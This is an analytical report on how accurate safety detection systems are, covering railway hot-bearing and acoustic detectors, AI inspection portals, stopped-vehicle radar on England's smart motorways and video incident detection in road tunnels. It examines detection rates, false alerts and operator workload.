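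An older industry survey gives a lower figure. *Roller Bearing System Failure Analysis* (Anderson and Althoff, 2005) reports that 447 of 630 hot-bearing inspections made around 1987 confirmed a hot bearing, which leaves 29% unconfirmed. The paper also shows that such counts are unreliable, because some railways recorded a bearing as a false removal if it had internal defects but no sign of heat, and different inspectors chose different codes for the same defect about half the time.

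### Listening for defects

Acoustic detectors use trackside microphones to pick up the noise of damaged bearings, which can reveal a defect before the bearing overheats. In an early trial by TTCI (2003), now MxV Rail, inspectors found defects serious enough to condemn the bearing in about 97% of those the detector flagged. This high positive predictive value does not measure how many defective bearings the detector missed.

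In another trial, published by the Federal Railroad Administration, researchers who studied the sound recordings by hand, without knowing which bearings were bad, identified just over 60% of the condemnable ones after several passes. Lowering the automatic detector's thresholds caught more defects but significantly raised the false-alarm rate. Other noise, such as the banging of a flat wheel, sometimes masked the sound of the bearing.

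A workshop may replace a wheelset, the axle with its wheels and bearings, solely because a hot-bearing detector raised an alert. If a railway then reports the share of alerts that led to a replacement, it is measuring how often staff complied with the detector. To measure how often the alerts were right, someone has to open the bearings and record their condition.

MxV Rail (2007) estimated that acoustic detectors could eventually reduce hot-bearing stops and burn-off accidents by up to 35%. In 2019, however, the United States and Canada had fewer than 30 of these detectors, and railways had set them to report only severe defects. A healthy bearing that heats up temporarily would not trigger an acoustic detector, so the detectors could in principle help distinguish temporary heating from damage.

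### Would lower limits have prevented the derailment?

The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that the crew might have found the failing bearing if the rules had required them to stop and inspect the train after a spike alert. The video from Salem supports this, since a crew who stopped there could have seen flames at the bearing. Soon after the accident, Keppen asked whether a rise of 65 degrees in about ten miles should be enough to stop a train.

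NTSB investigators put more weight on the measurement. According to Salem News' *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary* (2024), investigator Joey Rhine pointed out that fire is far hotter than 103°F above ambient, so the Salem detector should in theory have given a critical alarm. The Federal Railroad Administration, however, found that the detectors were working as designed and did not contribute to the accident. Both can be right, because calibration tests show whether a sensor correctly measures the surface it faces, and that surface may be much cooler than the burning part of the bearing.

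The effect of lowering an alarm limit therefore depends on the size of the reduction. Lowering the absolute limit from 200°F to 170°F would not have triggered an alarm at Salem, where the reading was 103°F. Triggering one would have required an absolute limit below 103°F, or a limit of 65 degrees or less on the rise between detectors.

Railways object that lower temperature limits would stop many healthy trains. The Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, notes in *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine* that healthy bearings can reach high temperatures in hot, sunny weather. This is a good argument against a low fixed limit, but a weaker one against a rule that compares one bearing's temperature rise with the rest of the train, because the weather affects the other bearings too. Such a rule would still flag healthy bearings whose rollers had temporarily slipped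 out of line.

The published accounts don't say how many spike alerts the desk received or what became of those bearings, so it isn't possible to estimate properly how often a stop rule would halt trains unnecessarily. Such a rule would probably have prevented this derailment, but only if the alert had reached the crew. The one analyst was occupied with three other trains, so relaying the alert would have required a second person at the desk or an automatic radio message.

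In *Safety Advisory 2023-01* (2024), the Federal Railroad Administration advised railways to match their response to the risk. As a first step, it recommended that trains carrying any quantity of hazardous material follow the industry's existing procedures for "key trains", which have special operating rules because of their hazardous cargo. A needless stop causes about the same disruption whatever the train carries, but missing an overheated bearing can do far more harm when the cargo is flammable liquid.

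### Changes to limits, trends and staffing

By June 2024 Norfolk Southern had put two people on duty at the desk and was trying to get to three, PBS reported. The large railways also agreed to reduce the average distance between detectors to about 15 miles, according to the Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Wayside Detector System Study* (2026). Closer spacing gives a trend rule more readings, with less time between them for a failing bearing to get worse. Research cited by Tarawneh and colleagues in 2019 had found little further benefit in going from 15 miles to about nine. Norfolk Southern's detectors were already 14 miles apart on average in 2022, but the gap between Salem and East Palestine was 19 miles.

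Under a revised industry rule that took effect on 1 July 2025, railways must remove a car from service at a detector reading of 170°F, down from 200°F, if staff confirm that the bearing is hotter than others. Norfolk Southern's rules already required a stop and inspection at 170°F in 2023, so for that railway the new rule changed what happens to the car after the inspection.

The shared trend rule is more relevant to what happened at Salem. Stephens (2024) reports in *FRA encourages railroads to make better use of hot bearing detector data* that Railinc, a rail data company, compared 150 algorithms in use at the large railways to identify the most effective one. All six large railways now run the chosen algorithm alongside their own and share its alerts, according to the Association of American Railroads. A railway that takes over a train from another can therefore learn that a bearing has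 been getting hotter. The association has not published the algorithm's detection rate or false discovery rate, or said whether the algorithm would have flagged the East Palestine bearing at Salem.

The July 2024 version of the Federal Railroad Administration's advisory recommends that railways staff their detector desks during all hours of operation, with trained replacements for anyone who takes a break or leaves to do other work. It also recommends setting limits for both single and repeated readings, and examining each step between detector and decision for failures that could mislead staff. The advisory is not binding and does not give a maximum number of alerts per analyst, so a railway would have to work that out from its own busiest hours.

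The advisory lists five more derailments that the agency suspected were caused by burnt bearings, and says that better decisions or analysis of detector data might have prevented at least three of them. It adds that the rate of bearing accidents had stayed roughly constant even though railways reported using more detectors. The Association of American Railroads reports that the overall train accident rate fell by 14% in 2025, but that figure covers all kinds of accidents, so it cannot show whether the new bearing rules worked.

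### AI inspection portals

Norfolk Southern installed its first AI inspection portal at Leetonia, Ohio, in 2023. Trains pass through an array of lights and cameras at up to 70 mph, and the cameras take about 1,000 pictures of each car. Each of 75 neural-network algorithms checks the pictures for a particular condition, such as a cracked wheel. The railway had seven portals by July 2025, according to *Next-Level Safety and Efficiency* (Luczak, 2025). The portals examine visible parts and do not replace the heat detectors.

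Specialists at the railway's detector desk receive the alerts and respond according to their severity. For the most serious alerts, the desk tells the crew to stop safely and inspect the car, and the crew sends back photographs from the trackside. About 99% of the conditions found are minor and can wait until the car next reaches a repair track, so the desk doesn't pass most findings to train crews. It still has to handle the serious ones promptly.

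In 2024 the railway dealt with more than 25,000 defects found by the portals, of which 85 were critical (87 according to Automation World's *Norfolk Southern Shows How AI-Powered Vision Systems Are Revolutionizing Industrial Inspection*). This is about 68 defects a day, with a critical one about every four days. These figures count defects that the railway identified and handled, so they can't be used to work out how many alerts reviewers rejected.

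Norfolk Southern describes the false alerts only in general terms. According to Georgia Tech's *Digital Inspection Portal Uses AI and Machine Vision to Examine Moving Trains* (2024), the algorithms were designed for "very low rates of false positives". The railway told Luczak much the same a year later, again without a number. The 2026 sources give no figure either. The Minnesota Department of Transportation asked railways for data on how well their detectors performed, but the railways withheld the details as sensitive for safety and security. In its study, the department describes machine vision portals as still in limited use nationally and warns that unnecessary stops add to journey times and costs.

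A Canadian National pilot could help measure what its defect-detection algorithms miss. The railway's portals normally send alerts to qualified railcar mechanics, who decide whether a defect needs immediate attention. Luczak reports that in the pilot, which covers some trains passing through Winnipeg, the mechanics inspect the pictures themselves without using the algorithms to find defects. If the railway also ran the algorithms on those pictures and checked by hand any cars on which the mechanics and the algorithms disagreed, it could count both the false alerts and the defects that the AI had missed. Canadian National is sharing data from the pilot with the Canadian regulator.

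## Stopped-vehicle radar on England's motorways

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and main A-roads, uses radar to detect vehicles that stop on motorways without a hard shoulder. When the company tested the system in 2022, about three quarters of the alerts were false, and about a third of stopped vehicles triggered no alert. In 2023, after a software upgrade, it reported that 6% of alerts were false, but it had also changed how it counted them. Neither the company's regulator nor the supplier describes the radar system as AI, though National Highways has tried using AI video analysis to test it.

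### Why these motorways need detection

On an "all lane running" motorway, the former hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane. Drivers in difficulty should pull into an emergency area, a marked bay beside the carriageway, but some vehicles break down before they reach one and stop in a live lane. Tyler, Simpson and Hoose (2016), in *Stationary Vehicle Detection System (SVD) Monitoring*, explain that this is especially dangerous when traffic is light and fast. In heavy traffic, older roadside sensors known as MIDAS detect the queue that soon forms behind the stopped vehicle and automatically lower the speed limit, but at night there may be no queue. The hazard log for these roads assumed that the off-peak risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane would more than triple compared with a motorway with a hard shoulder.

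On a part of the M25, London's orbital motorway, without radar, control room staff confirmed the location of a live-lane breakdown an average of 17 minutes after it happened. On another part with trial radar, this took about a minute. The one-minute figure covers only alerts that operators checked and confirmed, so it shows how much time radar can save when operators respond.

The government cancelled plans for new smart motorways in April 2023, citing drivers' lack of confidence and the cost. The existing ones remain in use, and by March 2025 National Highways had added 151 emergency areas to them.

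### From radar to lane closure

Each radar unit turns through a full circle four times a second. A spokesperson for the supplier, Navtech, said in the trade magazine Highways that the software tracks every vehicle in range and compares its speed and the length of any stop with the surrounding traffic. In the M25 trial, a vehicle had to stand still for 12 seconds before the system sent an alert.

The alert goes to a regional control room, and the software immediately displays "Report of obstruction" on message signs before the spot. An operator then acknowledges the alert, turns a camera towards the location and classifies what is there as a vehicle in a live lane, in an emergency area or somewhere else. If a vehicle is blocking a lane, the operator closes the lane with a red X on the overhead signals and sends a traffic officer. The operator checks the alert before closing a lane, which is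 more disruptive, but the milder warning on the signs appears before any check, so drivers also see it when the alert is false.

When traffic slows to 40 mph or less, the system should suppress alerts, because otherwise every car in a jam could trigger one.

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates National Highways, lists the company's targets for the radar in its *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022). The radar must detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles, and do so within 20 seconds. False alerts must make up less than 15% of all alerts. Operators must start investigating 99% of alerts within 30 seconds and classify 95% within 90 seconds. National Highways called the share of false alerts the "false detection rate" until 2024, when it adopted the standard term, "false discovery rate".

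The company told ORR that it had chosen these levels partly according to what the technology could achieve, and that a higher detection rate would mean waiting longer before each alert. In its risk assessment, it estimated that a system meeting the targets would cut the risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 51.8%. Raising the detection rate to 85% would increase that reduction only to 53.1%, according to ORR's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023). Both figures are modelled estimates that assume the rest of the process, including the operators, works as intended.

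### The M25 trial

The trial covered 13 km of the M25 with 27 radar units for 57 days in the winter of 2015–16. The system produced 3,346 alerts, or 59 a day. Tyler and colleagues classified 2,925 of them, mainly from camera footage.

| What the alert was for | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in an emergency area | 1,596 | 54.6% |
| Repeat of an earlier alert | 456 | 15.6% |
| Vehicle stopped or very slow in a live lane | 284 | 9.7% |
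| Vehicle on the slip roads of a service area | 238 | 8.1% |
| Roadworks or congestion | 99 | 3.4% |
| False alert | 252 | 8.6% |

Fewer than 9% of alerts were false by the trial's definition, but only about 10% were for new live-lane stops, the hazard for which Highways England (now National Highways) had commissioned the trial. Most of the others were nuisance alerts, since a car in an emergency area needed no particular response from the operator. If an evaluator counted every alert except those for new live-lane stops as false, the false discovery rate would be about 90% instead of under 9%.

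The trial's detection rate depended just as much on definitions. Reviewers watched more than 1,700 hours of footage from quiet periods between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. and found 294 stopped vehicles. The control room had received alerts for 192 of them, or 65%. Tyler and colleagues reported a detection rate of 86.4% because they counted another 62 "allowable" misses as detections.

In 45 of the 62 cases, the software withheld the alert by design, for example because warning signs were already on or because operators had switched off alerts for roadworks. Of the other 17 vehicles, one had stopped for less than 12 seconds and 16 were out of radar range. When Highways questioned the figures, Highways England admitted that the system had not detected those 17 at all. Counting them as misses lowers the rate to 81%, and given the trial's margin of error of 3.9 percentage points, the true rate could then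 be below the 80% target. The company argued for leaving them out, which gives just over 85%.

Both of those rates count alerts that nobody received as successes. A more useful rate for a control room leaves out the 45 withheld alerts and the very short stop. On that basis, the system sent alerts for 192 of 248 vehicles, or 77%. Leaving out the 16 vehicles beyond the radar's range as well raises the rate to 83%, so whether the system passed depends on whether those vehicles are counted. There is good reason to count them, because they were inside the trial area and their occupants were in no less danger for being out of range.

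### The 2022 tests

National Highways finished installing radar on its existing all lane running motorways in September 2022, six months early. ORR observed that this pace left little opportunity to apply lessons during the rollout.

The company tests the radar on each stretch of motorway, which it calls a scheme, when the radar enters service and then once a year. Reviewers compare 24 hours of recorded camera footage with the alerts from the same day, a process the company originally called "ground truthing". They can then count the stopped vehicles that triggered no alert, which they could not do from the control room's log alone, and the alerts for which there was no stopped vehicle.

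The first tests, on 17 schemes, produced poor results:

- The system detected 67.5% of stopped vehicles.
- 74.8% of alerts were false, with regional figures between 63.8% and 83.5%.
- The average time to an alert was 47.6 seconds, although about 65% came within 20 seconds, so a minority of very late alerts must have raised the average.

Separate control room records showed that, between April and August 2022, operators classified fewer than 70% of alerts within 90 seconds, against the target of 95%.

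The detection figure may be too low, because reviewers could not verify every event and ORR published the low end of the resulting range. The median scheme had a false discovery rate of 73%, however, so false alerts were not limited to a few bad sites.

An operator would have had to check four of these alerts to find one that counted as true, although each check could be quick. During a later visit, ORR's staff saw operators turn cameras towards alerts in a few seconds.

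### Alerts that counted as false although a vehicle had stopped

National Highways told ORR that some of the alerts it had recorded as false involved real stopped vehicles that needed no action. Some had stopped and then driven on, while others were in queues. Many of these were nuisance alerts, as this report uses the term.

The written definition of a false alert was also broad. In 2022 it covered any alert that did not relate to a stopped vehicle or whose data fell outside the "performance limits". Those limits included locating the vehicle to within 25 metres, so on a strict reading an alert for a real breakdown could count as false because it gave the wrong location. The definition ORR published a year later covered only alerts unrelated to a stopped vehicle.

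Short stops make the count even less reliable. ORR's *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2025) reports that National Highways later studied 1,089 stops and found that 76% lasted five minutes or less, with an average of two minutes. Many vehicles may therefore leave before an operator checks, making true alerts look false.

Different definitions of a false alert help explain why the share of false alerts was 9% in the M25 trial but 75% in 2022, with radar from the same supplier. The trial counted alerts for queuing vehicles as true, whereas the 2022 tests counted at least some of them as false. The sites also differed. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 2022 alerts, so the number for empty road is unknown.

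### Bursts of "mirroring" alerts

National Highways also blamed slow classification on short bursts of "mirroring", which could produce hundreds of alerts and overwhelm the operators. ORR does not explain the cause, but the term suggests radar reflections. In trials, large roadworks vehicles sometimes triggered alerts on the opposite carriageway, which Navtech attributed to the signal bouncing off the central barrier. Such alerts made up 14% of the total in an earlier trial on the M62 in northern England.

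Bursts of alerts can overwhelm operators even when the daily average is manageable. If 300 alerts arrive within a few minutes and each takes ten seconds to check, one operator needs 50 minutes to clear them. A true alert among them looks like the others and may wait most of that time. If the same 300 alerts were spread over a day, the false discovery rate would be identical, but the operator would have little difficulty. To find out whether operators can cope, a road authority has to record the largest number of alerts in any ten minutes as well as the daily total.

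### What the 2023 upgrade changed

National Highways developed software fixes to improve the radar's performance and filter out multiple alerts from queuing vehicles. It piloted them on three schemes, on the M1, M6 and M20, and finished installing them elsewhere on 14 June 2023. Tests on 21 schemes between June and October then gave a detection rate of 89%, a false discovery rate of 6% and an average time to alert of 12.2 seconds.

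The company had changed its test method in the meantime. Reviewers now excluded alerts from outside the area the radar was supposed to cover, as well as "unverified" alerts, for which they could not make every measurement from the footage. If a camera was pointing elsewhere when a vehicle stopped and turned towards it later, reviewers could not tell exactly when the vehicle had stopped, so they excluded the alert even if the vehicle was plainly visible. If the camera turned and showed an empty road, they could not tell whether the alert had been false or the vehicle had left.

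ORR's chief executive warned in a letter to National Highways, *Performance of stopped vehicle detection systems on smart motorways* (Larkinson, 2023), that the new method affected comparisons with 2022. According to ORR, reviewers classed 3,286 of 3,850 alerts (85%) as unverified, and these were excluded.

The published figures are not entirely consistent. ORR describes the remaining 564 as verified alerts, but its detailed results list them as stopped vehicles, 62 of which triggered no alert. The 6% comes from a different count, in which 78 of 1,299 alerts were false. If those 1,299 were among the 3,850, reviewers excluded about two thirds of the alerts, not 85%. That would be close to the 67% ORR later gave for five of the schemes tested in 2023.

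Repeated alerts also affect the rate. The 1,221 true alerts came from only 502 vehicles, an average of 2.4 each. Counting each vehicle once would leave 502 true alerts and 78 false ones, a false discovery rate of 13%, still just within the target. According to ORR's later glossary, the system shows the operator only one of several alerts for the same location, so 13% may be nearer to what operators experienced, unless the false alerts also included repeats.

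### How far the exclusions could mislead

Excluding unverified alerts does not distort the false-alert rate if they are false as often as the rest. The published data for 2024 allow a rough estimate of how large the error could be if they are not. That year's tests produced 2,180 alerts. Reviewers could verify about 830 and judged 49 of those false, which gives the official rate of 6%. National Highways then re-examined the footage for the other 1,352 and linked 378 to a stopped vehicle, leaving 974 unresolved.

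The false discovery rate for the whole set would be 2% if all 974 were true and 47% if all were false. Neither extreme is likely. Because so many stops are short, a camera that turns late will often show an empty road after a correct alert. Still, the official 6% describes only the alerts that cameras happened to record well, and the re-examination did not produce a corrected rate.

Reviewers could assess 73 of the unverified stops, and the radar had detected 69 of them, or 95%, compared with 86% of the verified ones. This gave ORR more confidence that the verified results were representative. The evidence would be stronger if ORR had explained how reviewers found those 73 stops, since any they found by following up an alert were bound to count as detected.

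National Highways also commissioned an independent review, which called the test method "capable and statistically meaningful" but suggested changes such as longer tests at sites with few stops.

The best evidence that the upgrade worked comes from the three pilot schemes. ORR had challenged National Highways to show that the improvement was due to the software rather than the new method. The company applied both the old and new methods to data from before and after the upgrade. Detection, false alerts and speed improved under both methods. The change of method therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least on those schemes, but ORR did not publish the size of the improvement.

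ORR's staff also visited a control room in 2023 and found that the volume of false alerts was "significantly lower" than on a similar visit the year before. One visit is a small sample and the staff gave no count, but their observation does not depend on which alerts reviewers excluded. Together with the pilot results, it makes a real and substantial reduction in false alerts very likely, although the fall from 75% to 6% overstates or understates that reduction by an unknown amount.

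Part of the benefit came from suppressing alerts for vehicles in queues. Many of these alerts were correct but useless, so suppressing them helps operators even if the radar has not become better at telling a stopped car from an empty lane.

### Results up to 2025

National Highways had to switch off the radar on many stretches in 2024 during roadworks for the new emergency areas, so it tested only 12 schemes that year. ORR's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (March 2026) gives results for all 25 schemes.

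| | Target | 2022 (old method) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | At least 80% | 67.5% | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| False discovery rate | Under 15% | 74.8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Average time to alert | 20 seconds | 47.6 s | 12.2 s | 12.9 s | 16.2 s |
| Schemes tested | | 17 | 21 | 12 | 25 |
| Stopped vehicles checked | | | 564 | 476 | 926 |

The system met all three national targets in 2025, though the detection rate has fallen slightly since 2023 and alerts have become slower. It detected 786 of the 926 stopped vehicles, 88% of those detected within 20 seconds, so about a quarter of stopped vehicles triggered either a late alert or none. Unverified alerts still make up about two thirds of the total across 19 of the schemes.

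Individual schemes had less even results, and 13 of the 75 results (three for each scheme) missed their targets. On the M1 between junctions 28 and 30, the radar detected 76% of stopped vehicles and took an average of 25.1 seconds to send an alert. On the M6 between junctions 13 and 15, 19% of alerts were false. The M20 scheme, one of the three pilots for the upgrade, detected only 77% of stopped vehicles. ORR wrote that all 13 were close to target, but the average time to an alert on the M1 between junctions 32 and 35a was 47.5 seconds, more than twice the limit.

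These results are unreliable because they are based on so few vehicles. The 47.5-second average comes from 13 detected vehicles, so one or two very late alerts could account for it. Radar on one section of the M1 between junctions 13 and 16 detected 22 of 29 vehicles, or 76%, which is consistent with a true rate of about 58% to 88%. However, that section has now missed the detection target three years running, which is harder to explain by chance. National Highways attributed the results for 2023 and 2024 to separate equipment faults. In the data it gave ORR for 2023, radar faults took an average of 5.3 days to fix, against a standard of 48 hours.

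### AI video analysis as a way of testing radar

National Highways tests each scheme for only 24 hours a year because watching a day of footage from every camera takes so much labour. In 2023 it was trying AI software that finds stopped vehicles in the recordings. Early results were comparable with manual review, and the company hoped to use the software in tests by June 2024, then perhaps in live operation alongside the radar. By early 2025 it had run successful trials on footage from the M6 but had not finished analysing the software's accuracy. In March 2026, ORR reported that the company was still investigating how video analysis could extend tests beyond 24 hours.

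Longer tests would help most with the weaker schemes, where 20 or 30 stops a year are too few to judge by. They would also introduce the AI's errors into the measurement. If both the software and the radar missed a stopped vehicle in fog or darkness, the stop would not be counted and the measured detection rate would be too high. If the software missed a vehicle that the radar had detected, the radar's correct alert might be counted as false. People would still need to review a sample of the footage, including stretches in which neither system found anything.

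Some alerts would also remain unverified, because software cannot find a vehicle in footage from a camera that was pointing the other way. Owners who judge any AI detector against incomplete recordings have the same problem.

### Did operators lose confidence or miss alerts?

In 2022 ORR warned that false alerts added to operators' workload, risked reducing operators' and drivers' confidence, and "could lead to real alerts being missed". It did not report measurements of lost confidence or missed alerts.

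The slow classification times in 2022 are consistent with the warning but do not prove it. Bursts of alerts could have slowed classification without any loss of trust. Camera problems could have done so too, as operators in the West Midlands control room told ORR that a new camera system's controls responded slowly and that repairs took too long. Monthly averages cannot separate these causes, but classification times for each hour and scheme might.

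The M25 trial gives more direct evidence that operators did not respond to many alerts in time. It recorded whether they began to investigate each alert before the vehicle left and the system cleared it. At first the alerts appeared only on screen, and operators began investigating 19.7% of them in time. After the trial team added a sound on 23 December 2015, the figure rose to 53.4%.

False alerts are unlikely to have been the main reason, because 91% of the classified alerts were true. The effect of the sound suggests that operators often had not noticed the alert. They also had other duties, and up to three of them shared responsibility for the radar. In the smaller M62 trial, one person on each shift was responsible for it, and there were about a third as many alerts a day. Operators there investigated 87% of alerts, even though the alerts made no sound. The two trials differed in too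 many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Nuisance alerts may have contributed on the M25, since more than half concerned emergency areas, and operators suggested removing those alerts or giving them a different priority.

In interviews and questionnaires, operators estimated that the system detected between 40% and 70% of stopped vehicles, below the official rate of 86.4%. Tyler and colleagues suggested that operators had mistaken many true alerts for false ones because the vehicle had left before they looked. The operators' estimates may also have been roughly right, since they could judge the system only by the alerts they received, which covered 65% of stopped vehicles in the night-time check.

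Leaving an alert until it clears is not always safe. In 8.5% of the cases Tyler and colleagues analysed, the system cleared the alert while the vehicle was still there, sometimes because passing traffic had made the radar lose track of it. They recommended that operators also review cleared alerts. This would add checks for staff who were already failing to reach almost half of the alerts in time.

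## Automatic incident detection in road tunnels and traffic control rooms

Engineers have been developing software to detect road incidents since the 1970s. Some of it infers incidents from changes in traffic speed and density, and some detects stopped vehicles, pedestrians or smoke on video. False alerts have hindered both types. *Traffic Management Center Use of Incident Detection Algorithms* (Williams and Guin, 2007) surveyed 32 control rooms in the United States and Canada and found that nine of the 17 with traffic-flow software had switched it off or were ignoring it. In simulator experiments in the 1990s, however, operators performed best with a system that gave more false alerts but also detected more incidents, and detected them sooner.

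### Inferring an incident from traffic flow

The traffic-flow method can detect an incident without a view of it. Wire loops in the road surface count vehicles and measure speed and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is above the loop). Most control rooms in the survey collected these readings every 20 or 30 seconds. When a vehicle blocks a lane, occupancy tends to rise upstream of the blockage and fall downstream. The software sends an alert if the readings change abruptly at one point or differ too much between neighbouring points. An early example, the California algorithm of 1976, put the readings through a series of yes-or-no tests with thresholds based on past traffic. Some later versions used neural networks.

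The method detects an incident only if it disrupts traffic. Like the older roadside sensors on England's motorways, it can miss a car that stops at night, and *A Systematic Review of Traffic Incident Detection Algorithms* lists low traffic volume as a reason for missed incidents. In stop-and-go traffic, the existing queue hides the effect of an incident. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Preliminary Human Factors Guidelines for Traffic Management Centers* add that ordinary traffic sometimes forms the same pattern as an incident, which causes a false alert.

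Rindt's review includes results from Chung and Rosalion's 1999 study of three algorithms. The last column below applies the algorithms' false alarm rates to a network that makes 15,480 checks an hour, the number implied by a projection for Salt Lake City in the same review.

| Algorithm | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Average time to detect | False alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California 8 (fixed rules) | 71% | 0.005% | 8.9 min | 0.8 |
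| DELOS (fixed rules, smoothed readings) | 73% | 0.03% | 5.5 min | 4.6 |
| Neural network | 97% | 0.176% | 5.2 min | 27 |

The neural network found far more incidents than California 8 but gave about 35 times as many false alerts. On the simple bell-curve assumption, its d′, a measure of how well a detector separates incidents from normal traffic, was about 4.8, compared with 4.4 for California 8. The network was therefore probably a somewhat better detector with a much lower threshold for raising an alert.

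None of the three was fast. Control rooms in the survey said that mobile phone calls alerted them to an incident after 4.5 minutes on average, so the software would have helped mainly with incidents that nobody reported promptly.

### Recognising an incident on video

Video software detects the hazard directly, so it can find a stopped car even when there is no queue behind it. Conventional systems use fixed image-processing rules rather than a trained neural network. They compare each frame with the previous one, or with a stored picture of the empty road, and treat a group of changed pixels as an object. They then track the object from frame to frame, sending a stopped-vehicle alert if it stays still for longer than a set time, or a wrong-way alert if it moves against the traffic.

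Video incident detection suits road tunnels because most tunnels with a staffed control room already have cameras, and some countries require automatic detection in certain tunnels. According to *Video Automatic Incident Detection (VAID)*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), serious vehicle fires normally develop after traffic has stopped, so a stopped-vehicle alert can reach the operator before the heat and smoke detectors respond. Manufacturers recommend a range of no more than 20 times the camera's height, or 100 metres for a camera five metres above the road. PIARC advises placing cameras every 50 to 80 metres so that their views overlap and one can fail without leaving a gap.

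Conventional software easily mistakes changes in light for changes on the road. A shadow that stays across a lane can look like a stopped vehicle. Headlights throw moving patches of light onto walls and wet road surfaces, sometimes well ahead of the vehicle. Rain and snow add movement to the picture, low sun near a tunnel entrance can wash out part of it, and switching the tunnel lights on or off changes all of it. Tall lorries hide smaller vehicles from the camera, so the software may miss them.

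PIARC recommends that owners detect only the types of event they strictly need to, because each type brings its own false alerts. An owner who adds debris detection to a system that detects stopped vehicles will get false debris alerts on top of the existing ones. Setting up and calibrating a system can take several months of live operation.

### Field evaluations of video detection

Results from published tests of conventional video systems vary widely, partly because lighting and camera positions differ so much between sites. The table gives results from studies that Rindt summarises.

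| Study | Where and what | Detection rate | Reported false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shehata and colleagues, 2008 | Tunnel system in one city | Not given | 25% |
| Shehata and colleagues, 2008 | Six cameras in another city | Not given | 48–80%, depending on camera |
| Margulici and Chiou, 2007 | Two commercial systems | 86% and 81% | 14% and 19% |
| Kim and colleagues, 2017 | 21 cameras, low-quality video | 25% | 30.9% |
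| Kim and colleagues, 2017 | 21 cameras, high-quality video | 80.4% | 8.9% |

These false alarm rates are almost certainly false discovery rates, meaning the share of alerts that were false, because they are far too high to be shares of all the checks a camera system makes. The two results from Margulici and Chiou are also suspicious, because in each one the detection rate and false alarm rate add up to exactly 100%. That would happen if their "detection rate" were really the share of alerts that were true, in which case the share of incidents the systems found is unknown.

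In the tunnel that Shehata and colleagues studied, static shadows caused 90% of the false alerts. In the other city, shadows, rain or snow, glare and other causes each accounted for roughly a quarter, though these shares changed with the season. A test run only in summer could therefore mislead the buyer about the winter workload.

Kim and colleagues found that better video reduced both kinds of error. They also traced some false alerts to cameras that had moved from their calibrated positions. If operators turn the same cameras to check alerts, each check may disrupt detection. The Mestarintunneli, a road tunnel on Helsinki's Ring Road I, has 48 cameras for incident management in addition to 24 traffic cameras, according to *Incident detection system safeguards drivers in tunnels 24/7*, an article by Fintraffic, Finland's traffic management company.

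Incidents are so rare that some tests provide almost no evidence of how often a detector misses them. In each of two evaluations in Rindt's review, only one vehicle stopped during the test, and the system detected it. A detector that missed half of all stopped vehicles would pass such a test half the time.

Owners can also reduce false alerts by setting the software to ignore places with difficult light. A 2017 government report from New South Wales, quoted by Rindt, warns that this creates blind spots. Operators need to know where these are, because a lack of alerts there does not mean the road is clear.

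Rindt's summaries do not include the number of false alerts per camera per day, which a control room could use to estimate its workload. He lists a vendor's figure of 0.72 false alerts a day for a product called X-AID, but does not say whether this is per camera or for a whole installation. A control room with 48 cameras would get about 35 false alerts a day if the figure is per camera, and fewer than one if it is for the whole installation.

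### How deep learning changes the errors

A deep-learning system uses a neural network trained on pictures of vehicles and people. A patch of light on a wall changes the pixels but is not shaped like a car, so the network is less likely to mistake it for one. The network may still miss a real hazard that glare or another vehicle partly hides, or that looks unlike its training pictures, such as an oddly shaped piece of lost cargo.

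*Enhancing Automatic Incident Detection (AID) Efficiency with CT-ADL Technology on tunnels* (2024), a case study by the vendor Citilog, gives a before-and-after comparison for a French tunnel with 24 cameras and two tubes, each 330 metres long. With the company's conventional software, each camera gave one false alert every three days, or eight a day for the tunnel. Light effects caused two thirds of these, "vehicle projections" (probably the light or shadows that passing vehicles cast) caused 19%, and water on the road caused 14%.

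After the change to deep learning, each camera gave one false alert every ten days, or 2.4 a day for the whole tunnel. This is a 70% reduction, although Citilog puts it at about 75%. The company also reports that the new system eliminated all false alerts for pedestrians and 94% of those for stopped vehicles.

These figures are plausible, since a trained network should handle disturbances from light and water better. But Citilog sells the system, and the case study does not give the length of either period or the detection rate before and after the change. A higher threshold could have produced some of the reduction by missing more incidents. The tunnel's owner could check this by running both systems on the same recordings, including staged breakdowns, some of them in poor light.

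Citilog's *Incident Detection in Tunnels* also advertises a neural network designed to eliminate false alerts. If such a network only reviews alerts from an earlier stage, it cannot recover incidents that the earlier stage missed, and it may reject some true alerts. The system's detection rate can then only stay the same or fall, even as the share of alerts that are true rises.

AI can also sort alerts after detection. The Georgia Department of Transportation's *Detection technology testbed on I-475*, a study of video detection that ended in 2020, proposed using machine learning to group related alerts, filter out most non-critical ones and attach a confidence value to the rest. This could reduce nuisance alerts as well as false ones.

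### Control rooms that switched detection off

Williams and Guin approached 39 large control rooms, and 32 responded. About half the respondents set their centre's policy on incident detection, and most of the others could influence it.

| Traffic-flow detection software | Control rooms |
|---|---|
| Not installed | 15 |
| Installed and fully working | 4 |
| Installed and partly working | 4 |
| Installed but disabled | 7 |
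| Installed but ignored | 2 |

The respondents gave false alerts as the main reason for limited use, followed by difficulty calibrating the software. Low detection rates came third, probably because phone calls, patrols and cameras would usually reveal a serious incident anyway. 70% of respondents considered their existing detection methods insufficient, so the limited use was not due to a lack of interest.

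On average, respondents would accept at most three false alerts an hour or ten a day. Three an hour would add up to 72 a day, so they may have been willing to tolerate a busy hour but not a whole day like it. California 8, the algorithm with the lowest false alarm rate in the 1999 comparison, would give about 19 false alerts a day on the network with 15,480 checks an hour, which would meet the hourly limit but exceed the daily one.

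Some algorithms had far higher false alarm rates. The Salt Lake City projection includes a version of the California algorithm with a rate of 1.73%, which would have produced 268 false alerts an hour. Checking them at ten seconds each would have taken one operator 45 minutes of every hour, a workload that would have been reason enough to switch the system off.

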